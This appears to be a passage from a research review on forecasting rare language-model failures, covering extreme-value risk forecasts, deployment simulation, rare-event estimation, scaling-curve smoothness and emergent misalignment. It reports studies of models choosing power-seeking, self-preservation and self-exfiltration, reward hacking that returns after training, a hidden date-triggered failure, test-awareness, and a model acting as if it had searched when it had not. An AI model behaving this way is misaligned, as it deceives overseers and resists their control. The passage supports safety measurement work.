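Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky, because small chances add up over many queries.

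### Why the tail becomes a straight line

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The inner logarithm spreads out small probabilities, and the outer one removes the upper limit at 100%. A probability of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 50% gives 0.37 and 99% gives 4.6.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, suggests what the highest scores should look like. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows one of only three kinds of curve. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, arises when the upper tail thins out roughly exponentially. Each equal step up in score then divides the share of queries above it by the same factor, and the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line:

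log(share of queries above ψ) = c − kψ.

At the score that one query in n exceeds, the share is 1/n, so

ψ(n) = (log n + c)/k.

The score therefore rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in n. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law, in which −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(−1/k).

The theory doesn't guarantee this line. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, and the other two kinds of curve have tails that bend. Even a bell curve, whose maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is only approximately straight over short stretches. Experiments are needed to test whether the line extends far enough to forecast behavior at deployment.

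### A worked forecast

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, but two made-up points are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.01% and the highest is 0.1%. These are estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), respectively, and the line through the two points has k = 8.0 and c = −22.4.

| n | Score ψ | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
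|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by 0.75. No query in the test failed more than once in 1,000 tries, but the forecast for a deployment of a million queries includes one that fails about once in 18 tries.

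The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the highest elicitation probability in the test had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 5.9% instead of 2.1%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### Forecasts of dangerous answers

The misuse tests covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 different queries. Jones and colleagues split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, the behavior was a specific harmful answer written in advance, because a single pass through the model gives its exact probability.

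For comparison, a log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores in each test set. It relies mostly on ordinary queries, while the Gumbel method uses only the most extreme ones. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Misuse forecast | Gumbel method, average error | Log-normal baseline, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
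| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The Gumbel method's average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's error barely fell.

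These forecasts are useful but imprecise. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

The probability of one exact sentence also doesn't reliably indicate the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. This is encouraging, but the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries, and the probabilities were much larger, so there was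 less room to be wrong by many powers of ten.

### Forecasts of power-seeking

In separate experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how often a model would choose a misaligned action when nobody was trying to misuse it. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a particular job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields such as sales and medicine and 15 tones such as patient and authoritative. Here n is the number of system prompts, so the worst case is the system prompt most likely to lead to the misaligned action.

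The same model then answered 107 two-choice questions. Of these, 41 tested for power-seeking, 33 for self-preservation (such as resisting a shutdown) and 33 for self-exfiltration, in which a model moves its weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

The forecast probability for the worst system prompt on each question was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. The average error rose to 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline in the more relevant cases, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not. The forecasts were too low only 24% of the time, while the baseline's were too low about 90% of the time in the smaller tests.

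Jones and colleagues also forecast how many system prompts would make the model prefer the misaligned option, using only tests in which none did. The Gumbel method's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 11, and the baseline's by more than 10,000. But the Gumbel method had no clear advantage when they combined answers across random sets of ten questions, which arguably comes closer to measuring a general tendency than using any single question.

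The small errors on single questions don't show that power-seeking is easier to forecast than misuse. A model choosing between two options often gives each a substantial probability, while one exact harmful sentence can have a probability far below one in a million. Some of the questions were also mild. In one, a government agency lets the model either analyze the agency's existing policies or create new ones, and creating new ones counts as power-seeking. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

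### What a small test can miss

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if attackers adapt their queries to the model's answers, or if users find new uses for the model. The largest deployment sets were also small compared with real deployments. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on logarithmic axes. But going from a test of 1,000 queries to 100,000 spans two factors of ten, and going to a billion spans six, so the line would have to stay straight three times as far.

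Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The forecast estimated the risk that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. It was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, the forecast from a test of 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment set of only 2,050.

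They trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the highest test scores, which makes forecasts from ten scores too high on average. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is a bend in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of query missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low.

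Missing a rare kind of query is the most worrying of these errors because nothing in the test reveals it. If one query in 10,000 is unusually dangerous, a test of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, no formula can predict the rare scores from a test that missed them. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that test and deployment distributions can be extremely close in KL distance and still have very different worst cases.

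Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores fall on the forecast line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Lighter fine-tuning that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training works only if it includes examples of the rare queries, so it can't protect against dangers that nobody thought to include.

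### Forecasts checked against real traffic

A developer with a deployed model can reduce the mismatch between test and deployment by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared these rates with those in real traffic. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior and about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

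When a behavior's real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For behaviors also covered by OpenAI's standard tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would be unchanged from the previous model, though its predictions were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed substantially.

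The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the mix of conversations mattered less for the largest errors, but the rate of a behavior often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

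Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, any forecast from that test would be unreliable.

This study counts failures instead of extrapolating from near misses, so it can't reliably detect the rarest ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Combining the two methods would be a natural next step, but no published work seems to have tested the extreme-value forecast against a full-scale deployment.

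### Probabilities too small to sample

To extrapolate from near misses, a developer must first measure them, and ordinary sampling requires many samples when p is small. Importance sampling is a standard solution. The researcher samples answers from a model altered to fail more often, then weights each answer to correct for the alteration. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/100. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just one prewritten sentence, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

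They also found that harmless-looking rewordings can change the probability greatly. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test that includes only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk. Their estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%, which served as the deployment set. This was an easy test, though, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large and nearly every request had rewordings in both parts.

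*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a different source of rarity. Its models always give the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often random inputs lead to a particular token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events. They got the true values from about 4 billion runs.

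One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other, activation extrapolation, makes its estimate from the model's internal states and doesn't need to find such an input. Its best version splits the internal state on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 real states this gives about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

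Wu and Hilton still want better methods of the second kind, because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. A safety failure could be similarly hidden. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The near misses in an ordinary test might give no hint of such a failure.

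Activation extrapolation is far from being able to detect rare behavior at deployment. Wu and Hilton tested it only on models with up to four layers, with independently chosen input tokens and single-token outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new method in the same setting that also works on internal activations.

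## Why are these quantities smooth?

Every forecast so far relies on a curve continuing as it began. The curves for best-of-n, reinforcement learning, repeated attempts and shots are often surprisingly regular, given how messy a language model's behavior is. But "regular" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

A curve is smooth if a small change in effort produces only a small change in the result. It can be extrapolated if measurements over one range predict the results over the next. It is a power law if it has the form y = a·x^(−b).

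A smooth curve can be useless for forecasting. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small language models that moved away from reward hacking during training, solved problems honestly for a while, then went back to hacking. They went back sooner when fewer correct answers were allowed to count toward each update. Anyone who had fitted a curve during the honest phase would probably have forecast that hacking would disappear.

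A curve can also extrapolate well without being a power law. The best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues used to predict results at 60,000 draws rises and then falls, which no power law does.

### The argument from a fixed target

A fairly simple argument explains the smoothness. It has four premises:

1. The target stays fixed while effort increases.
2. Effort increases in small, equal steps.
3. The result is an average over many items, such as prompts or harmful requests.
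4. The score for each item is continuous, so a slightly different output gets a slightly different score.

If all four hold, one more step of effort should change each item's score only a little, so the average can't jump. This argument works for any behavior. The curve for a model's spelling mistakes should be as smooth as the one for its weapon-making instructions, so we learn very little about a behavior from the smoothness of its curve.

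For repeated attempts, we can turn the argument into a proof. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds independently with a fixed probability p, which can vary between requests. Then the expected share of requests first broken on attempt N + 1 is the average of p(1 − p)^N over all requests. This share never increases with N, and it has a ceiling whatever the values of p. For the hundredth attempt, the ceiling is about 0.4%.

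The curve's steepness is also limited. If a fraction F of the requests still hasn't succeeded after N attempts, then at least F^r still won't have succeeded after r times as many, because the average of a power is never less than the power of the average (for r of at least 1). Going from 10% success to 90% means F falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and 0.9^r reaches 0.1 only when r is about 22. So it takes at least about 22 times as many attempts, for any model and any set of requests. If a measured curve rose much faster than that, either the attempts weren't independent or the target had changed.

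With best-of-n, the average gold reward also changes gradually once n is large, because drawing one more answer barely changes how much weight selection gives to each percentile of the proxy's ranking. This holds even if gold reward differs sharply between neighboring percentiles.

Reinforcement learning and many-shot prompts have no such guarantee. Each training step changes the policy that takes the next step, and each example changes how the model treats the rest of the prompt, so small effects can compound. This compounding is how steadily growing odds produced a sudden rise in the earlier illustrations of reward hacking and Bayesian learning. A developer who checks only occasionally sees a jump in such a curve, even though it is smooth when measured at every step.

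### Big steps and shared discoveries

The assumption that steps are small fails if a single step can change a lot. For example, the true score collapsed in a run by Arunkumar and colleagues that did not limit the size of each update, though a single run is only suggestive.

Universal jailbreaks are a clearer case. A random attempt at one request doesn't help with the next, but an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can suddenly break most requests in an area. At the 6.3% success rate per random try that Timm and colleagues measured for Grok 4.5, the chance of having found one is 48% after 10 tries and 93% after 40, if tries are independent. Across a large population of attackers, the share who have found one therefore rises smoothly, even though each attacker's own success rate jumps.

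### What averaging can hide

Suppose every harmful request has a threshold, a number of shots below which the model always refuses and above which it always complies, so that each request's curve is a step. The average over 1,000 requests still rises smoothly if the thresholds are widely spread, but it jumps if all the requests share one threshold. Averaging therefore smooths the curve only when the items differ. Differences between prompts are why the gold reward for Gao and colleagues' riddle could jump around while the average over many prompts followed the formula.

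In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across training runs. They trained small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each model size, they trained hundreds of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share in the successful group grew gradually and average accuracy rose fairly smoothly. But the most common result jumped, as did many curves built from one run at each size.

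They then made 80 copies of a pretrained Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of each copy with a different seed, and continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of models stayed near zero and another scored 25% (the score for guessing) or more. When questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 models scored around 25% or better.

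A developer usually releases one trained model, which can differ from the average of 80. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains one model at each of several sizes and extrapolates to the next size. It doesn't affect an experimenter who adds attempts against a single finished model, because the outcome of training is already fixed.

### How a pass/fail score creates a jump

A score that is either 0 or 1 can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explain this with a simple calculation. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability

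p^L.

For a 20-digit answer, increasing p from 70% to 80% raises the chance of a perfect answer only from 0.08% to 1.2%. The chance is 12% at p = 90% and 82% at p = 99%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with p = 70% would probably get no answers right, which makes the later rise look sudden.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using the arithmetic skills of GPT-3 models, which other researchers had described as emerging suddenly with size. When the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other grading multiple-choice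 answers as right or wrong.

This explains many apparent jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found a tipping point on exam questions even when the score was the probability of the correct choice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks where jumps persist, including modular arithmetic. It also objects that the BIG-Bench analysis used too strict a test for a jump. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, far below the threshold of 100. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of models also remained visible under continuous scores.

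Jailbreak studies also score each answer pass/fail, as harmful or not. Their curves are smooth anyway because chance and the variety of requests spread the successes out. When the success rate is close to zero, a continuous score is much more informative than a pass/fail one, as the many-shot experiments showed.

### Changing the model instead of the effort

If a fixed target helps to keep curves smooth, experiments that change the model while holding effort roughly constant should sometimes produce jumps. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran such experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards across these environments and kept each fixed while varying the size of the agent's network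 by two to four orders of magnitude.

With five of the nine proxies, larger agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Three of these abrupt drops were in the traffic environment and one in the pandemic environment.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars with slight disruption to the others. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway.

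This also suggests why averaging didn't smooth out the drop. An agent that has learned to block the ramp does so in nearly every simulated run, so averaging over runs makes no difference. A chatbot's answers to thousands of unrelated prompts are more likely to go wrong at different points.

The abruptness may be partly an accident of sampling, as in the experiments with random seeds. The monitoring benchmark that Pan and colleagues built from their traffic and pandemic agents has only 10 to 23 trained agents for each proxy. Many more runs at each size might have shown the blocking strategy becoming gradually more common. That would not much help someone who trains only one agent, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

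"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" treats network size, training time and the precision of an agent's actions all as "optimization power", so it doesn't sharply separate capability from effort. As training time increased in its Atari game, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, much as it does in the overoptimization curves.

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, varied capability in jailbreaking. One language model attacked another through conversation, in more than 500 pairings. A later version covers 22 attackers and 29 targets, with about 25 attempts per request throughout. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

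log( ASR/(1 − ASR) ) = 1.73·g − 0.79,

where g is the attacker's capability minus the target's, on a scale based on benchmark scores.

| Capability gap g | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|
| +2 | 94% |
| +1 | 72% |
| 0 | 31% |
| −1 | 7% |
| −2 | 1% |

The "sharp" drop is thus the steep part of a smooth S-shaped curve. Individual attacker-target pairs are much more scattered. On average, the curve explains about 64% of the variation in success against a given target, and some early Llama models don't fit the trend. Unlike a count of attempts, capability summarizes many differences between models, so two attackers with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in how persuasive they are.

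More capable models don't always hack rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well coding agents did on tests they could see and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden results, though even the strongest had some gap.

So changing the model removes a reason to expect smoothness, but it doesn't guarantee a jump. The evidence for jumps comes mainly from small agents in simulators, where one strategy can take over every run.

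### Is a fixed target necessary?

Gao and colleagues found that the constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, although each size was a separately trained network. A fixed target therefore can't be necessary for smoothness, even if it helps.

The other premises still held in that experiment, since the gold reward was continuous and averaged over many prompts, and the reward models shared their training data and basic design. Successive commercial models usually differ in much more than size. Smooth change within one training recipe is therefore good evidence for interpolating between sizes, but weaker evidence for forecasting a successor trained in a new way.

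### Where the exponents come from

Averaging can explain why a curve is smooth, but not why its exponent is 0.3 rather than 3. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a common explanation for capability curves that has the same limitation. Suppose a model learns many separate skills, one after another, and the importance of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−1.5). After the model has learned k skills, its error is proportional to the total importance of the rest, which is roughly proportional to k^(−0.5). If importance fell as k^(−2), the error would fall roughly as k^(−1). If there were a fixed number of equally important skills, the error would fall linearly with k. The average is smooth in all three cases, and only the relative importance of the skills determines its form.

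The exponent for repeated attempts comes from how many requests have a success probability near zero, and the square root in the overoptimization formulas comes from the bell curve of rewards. The bell curve predicts an exponent of one half, but the theory of repeated attempts allows any positive exponent, so researchers have to measure it for each combination of model, attack and set of requests.

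### How much a straight line proves

Even a line that stays straight over two or three powers of ten is weak evidence for a power law. If a power law with an exponent of 0.5 starts at the same height as a curve whose exponent drifts from 0.4 at x = 1 to 0.6 at x = 100, the two meet again at x = 100 and never differ by more than 12% in between. Modest measurement error could hide that difference. If the drift continues, they differ by a factor of 2.5 at x = 10,000 and by a factor of 16 at x = 1,000,000.

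The jailbreak data of Hughes and colleagues also span a small vertical range. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, −log ASR fell only by a factor of 3 to 9, depending on the model. Many gently bending curves would look straight over such a small drop.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) presents a stricter procedure for distributions, such as the sizes of cities. The procedure fits a power law to the upper tail and generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law. It rejects the law if no more than a tenth of them fit as badly as the real data. Finally, it compares the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

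Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. It ruled out a power law for seven, including earthquake intensities and personal wealth. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but most were also consistent with a rival distribution. The only truly convincing case was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. They warn that rival distributions can be indistinguishable within the data and still give enormously different forecasts of rare, extreme events.

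The procedure doesn't apply directly to a curve of success against attempts, because the points on the curve all reuse the same attempts. It could apply to the distribution of success probabilities across requests, which determines the exponent, but the data are limited. Clauset and colleagues found that locating the start of a power-law tail reliably takes about 1,000 observations within the tail, and Hughes and colleagues tested only 159 requests in total.

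### Which curves get published

Researchers may also be more likely to publish clean curves than ragged ones, and they have wide freedom to choose a formula. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) lists published scaling laws with two to six constants. It also lists a flexible form with at least five constants, which its inventors fitted to more than 100 curves. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) mentions the opposite risk, that a familiar formula may appear only because researchers gave the fit too little freedom.

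Researchers have published some exceptions. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law for repeated attempts, and Kim and colleagues found that many-shot attacks sometimes worked less well as prompts grew. Publication therefore doesn't filter out every irregular curve, but nobody knows how many remain unpublished. Forecasts that researchers fixed before seeing the data, such as Gao and colleagues' prediction for best-of-n, are the least open to this doubt, but few of the laws have passed such a test.

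## Could dispositions follow similar laws?

The gold reward and the attack success rate both describe what a model does when someone applies a known amount of effort to it. Developers would also like to forecast dispositions, which are tendencies that persist across situations, such as dishonesty or power-seeking. A law for a disposition would need a numerical measure of the tendency, a variable that researchers can increase in known amounts, and a clear statement of what stays fixed as they increase it. Candidates for that variable include the model's size, the amount of harmful training data, the pressure that a situation puts on the model, and the number of queries it answers.

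### A disposition as a distribution

For a fixed model, the case for extending the laws to dispositions is fairly simple. In each situation, the model has some elicitation probability p of, for example, telling a lie. The distribution of p over all the situations the model might meet can serve as the definition of its dishonesty. The same kind of distribution, with p as the chance of a harmful answer to each harmful request, determines the exponent for repeated attempts. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the premises that make the curves smooth can hold for both.

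An average alone would not show how a model's behavior varies across situations. Suppose two models each lie in 1% of their answers. One lies 1% of the time in every situation, while the other always lies in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest. After 100 independent answers in each situation, the first model has lied at least once in 63% of the situations, and the second has lied in only 1%.

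The number of queries is a well-defined axis under this definition, and Jones and colleagues use it to forecast power-seeking. Their forecasts cover only two-choice questions, so a scaling law in the number of queries is plausible for a fixed model but not yet shown for open-ended behavior.

The distribution also depends on which situations count and how often each occurs. Jailbreak researchers can at least share a list of requests such as HarmBench, but a list of the situations in which a model might lie would be much harder to write.

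### Model size

The clearest claim of a power law in model size concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. This ability is closer to knowledge than to a disposition, but it matters for measuring dispositions because a model could behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this awareness in the models' internal activations. At each layer, they used the average difference between activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts as a direction, then scored 400 other prompts by the position of their activations along it. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups using AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores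 carry no information. Across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the distance from 0.5 at each model's best layer tended to increase with size.

This is weak evidence for a power law. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or measure of fit. A power law also couldn't continue for long, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance rose from 0.1 at 1 billion parameters to 0.3 at 100 billion, a power law would predict 0.52 at a trillion. Taking the best layer also slightly favors larger models, since they have more layers to choose from.

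Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models, in which awareness did not rise with size, out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous. They linked the anomaly to reports that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. They also found that changing the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's) substantially lowered the result for a 20-billion-parameter model.

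Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from a test or from deployment, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC at the best layer | Correct when asked |
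|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Neither measure rises steadily with size in Qwen, and both fall in Gemma. The replication is inexact because the Gemma and Llama versions differ from those in the earlier study. But Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts, which weakens the original reason for leaving Qwen out.

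The two measures also give conflicting results. The smallest Llama model has the highest AUROC of all, but its answers are close to guesswork, and it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Its activations may contain information that its answers don't use.

A high AUROC may not always reflect awareness. In the two largest Qwen models, the best layer was near the start of the network. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, which would make it available earlier. For the 14-billion-parameter model, there is a simpler explanation. Its best layer is at a relative depth of 0.021, the first of 48 layers, and the measurement uses the activations that enter this layer. At that point the model has not yet combined information across words, so the score can reflect only which words a prompt contains.

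No law in model size has therefore been shown for evaluation awareness, and the evidence within families is against a universal one.

### Training dose

Another way to look for a law is to vary the amount of harmful training data. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow to broad bad behavior is called emergent misalignment.

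Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how misalignment depends on the mix of training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. They then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. In one condition, they used a system prompt to instruct the model to format its answer as Python code, which made the questions resemble the training data.

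With this coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code. As insecure code went from 20% to 90% of the data, the rate rose from 22.3% to 25.0% for GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The rise was far from proportional, because most of the effect had already appeared by 20%.

Without the coding prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% at every share up to 90%. Pure insecure code makes both models misaligned on ordinary questions too, so most of the change without the coding prompt must come between 90% and 100%. Whether the onset looks gradual or sudden therefore depends on the test prompts.

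A model's overall rate of misaligned answers also depends on how many of its queries resemble the coding prompt. The GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code would give misaligned answers at most about 0.6% of the time if 1% of its queries resembled that prompt, and about 13% of the time if half of them did.

Results for individual questions were less regular than the average. For some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, and for others it appeared abruptly beyond a threshold. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at several shares to check that the peaks weren't due to chance. Averaging over eight questions can hide much of this variation, and a different eight might give a different curve.

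The amount of harmless data needed to remove misalignment also depends on the test. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit misalignment with coding cues after 10,000 harmless examples.

### What counts as one unit of dose

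A law needs to specify whether the dose is the share of harmful examples, their number or the number of training steps. In experiments with a harmless trait, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same share of trait-related examples had a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. They also mention earlier work in which the number of poisoned documents mattered but the amount of clean data hardly did.

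Harmful examples also differ in how much they affect misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) selected examples by their estimated influence on the model. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%. Removing a fifth of the harmful examples could lower the rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which were removed. If researchers drew the examples at random, these differences should mostly average out, so a curve for random samples could still be regular, but it would be of little use for predicting the effect of a dataset that someone had selected.

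Training steps are easy to count, but they change more than one thing at once. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers in areas such as health and law. Misalignment grew during training, but later versions of the model were also less coherent. The researchers therefore reported the last version with less than 5% incoherent answers, so the end of the curve depends partly on this limit.

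The same researchers found that one pattern in the models' activations, which they call a toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. It sometimes indicated misalignment before any appeared in sampled answers. Misalignment that seems to appear suddenly may therefore follow a gradual internal change, much as the probability of a harmful answer can rise a long way before one appears in a sample.

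Dispositions could plausibly follow a scaling law in training dose if the training recipe and the test stay fixed and the examples are drawn at random from one source. No published study seems to have fitted such a law and then used it to predict the effect of a larger dose.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehavior

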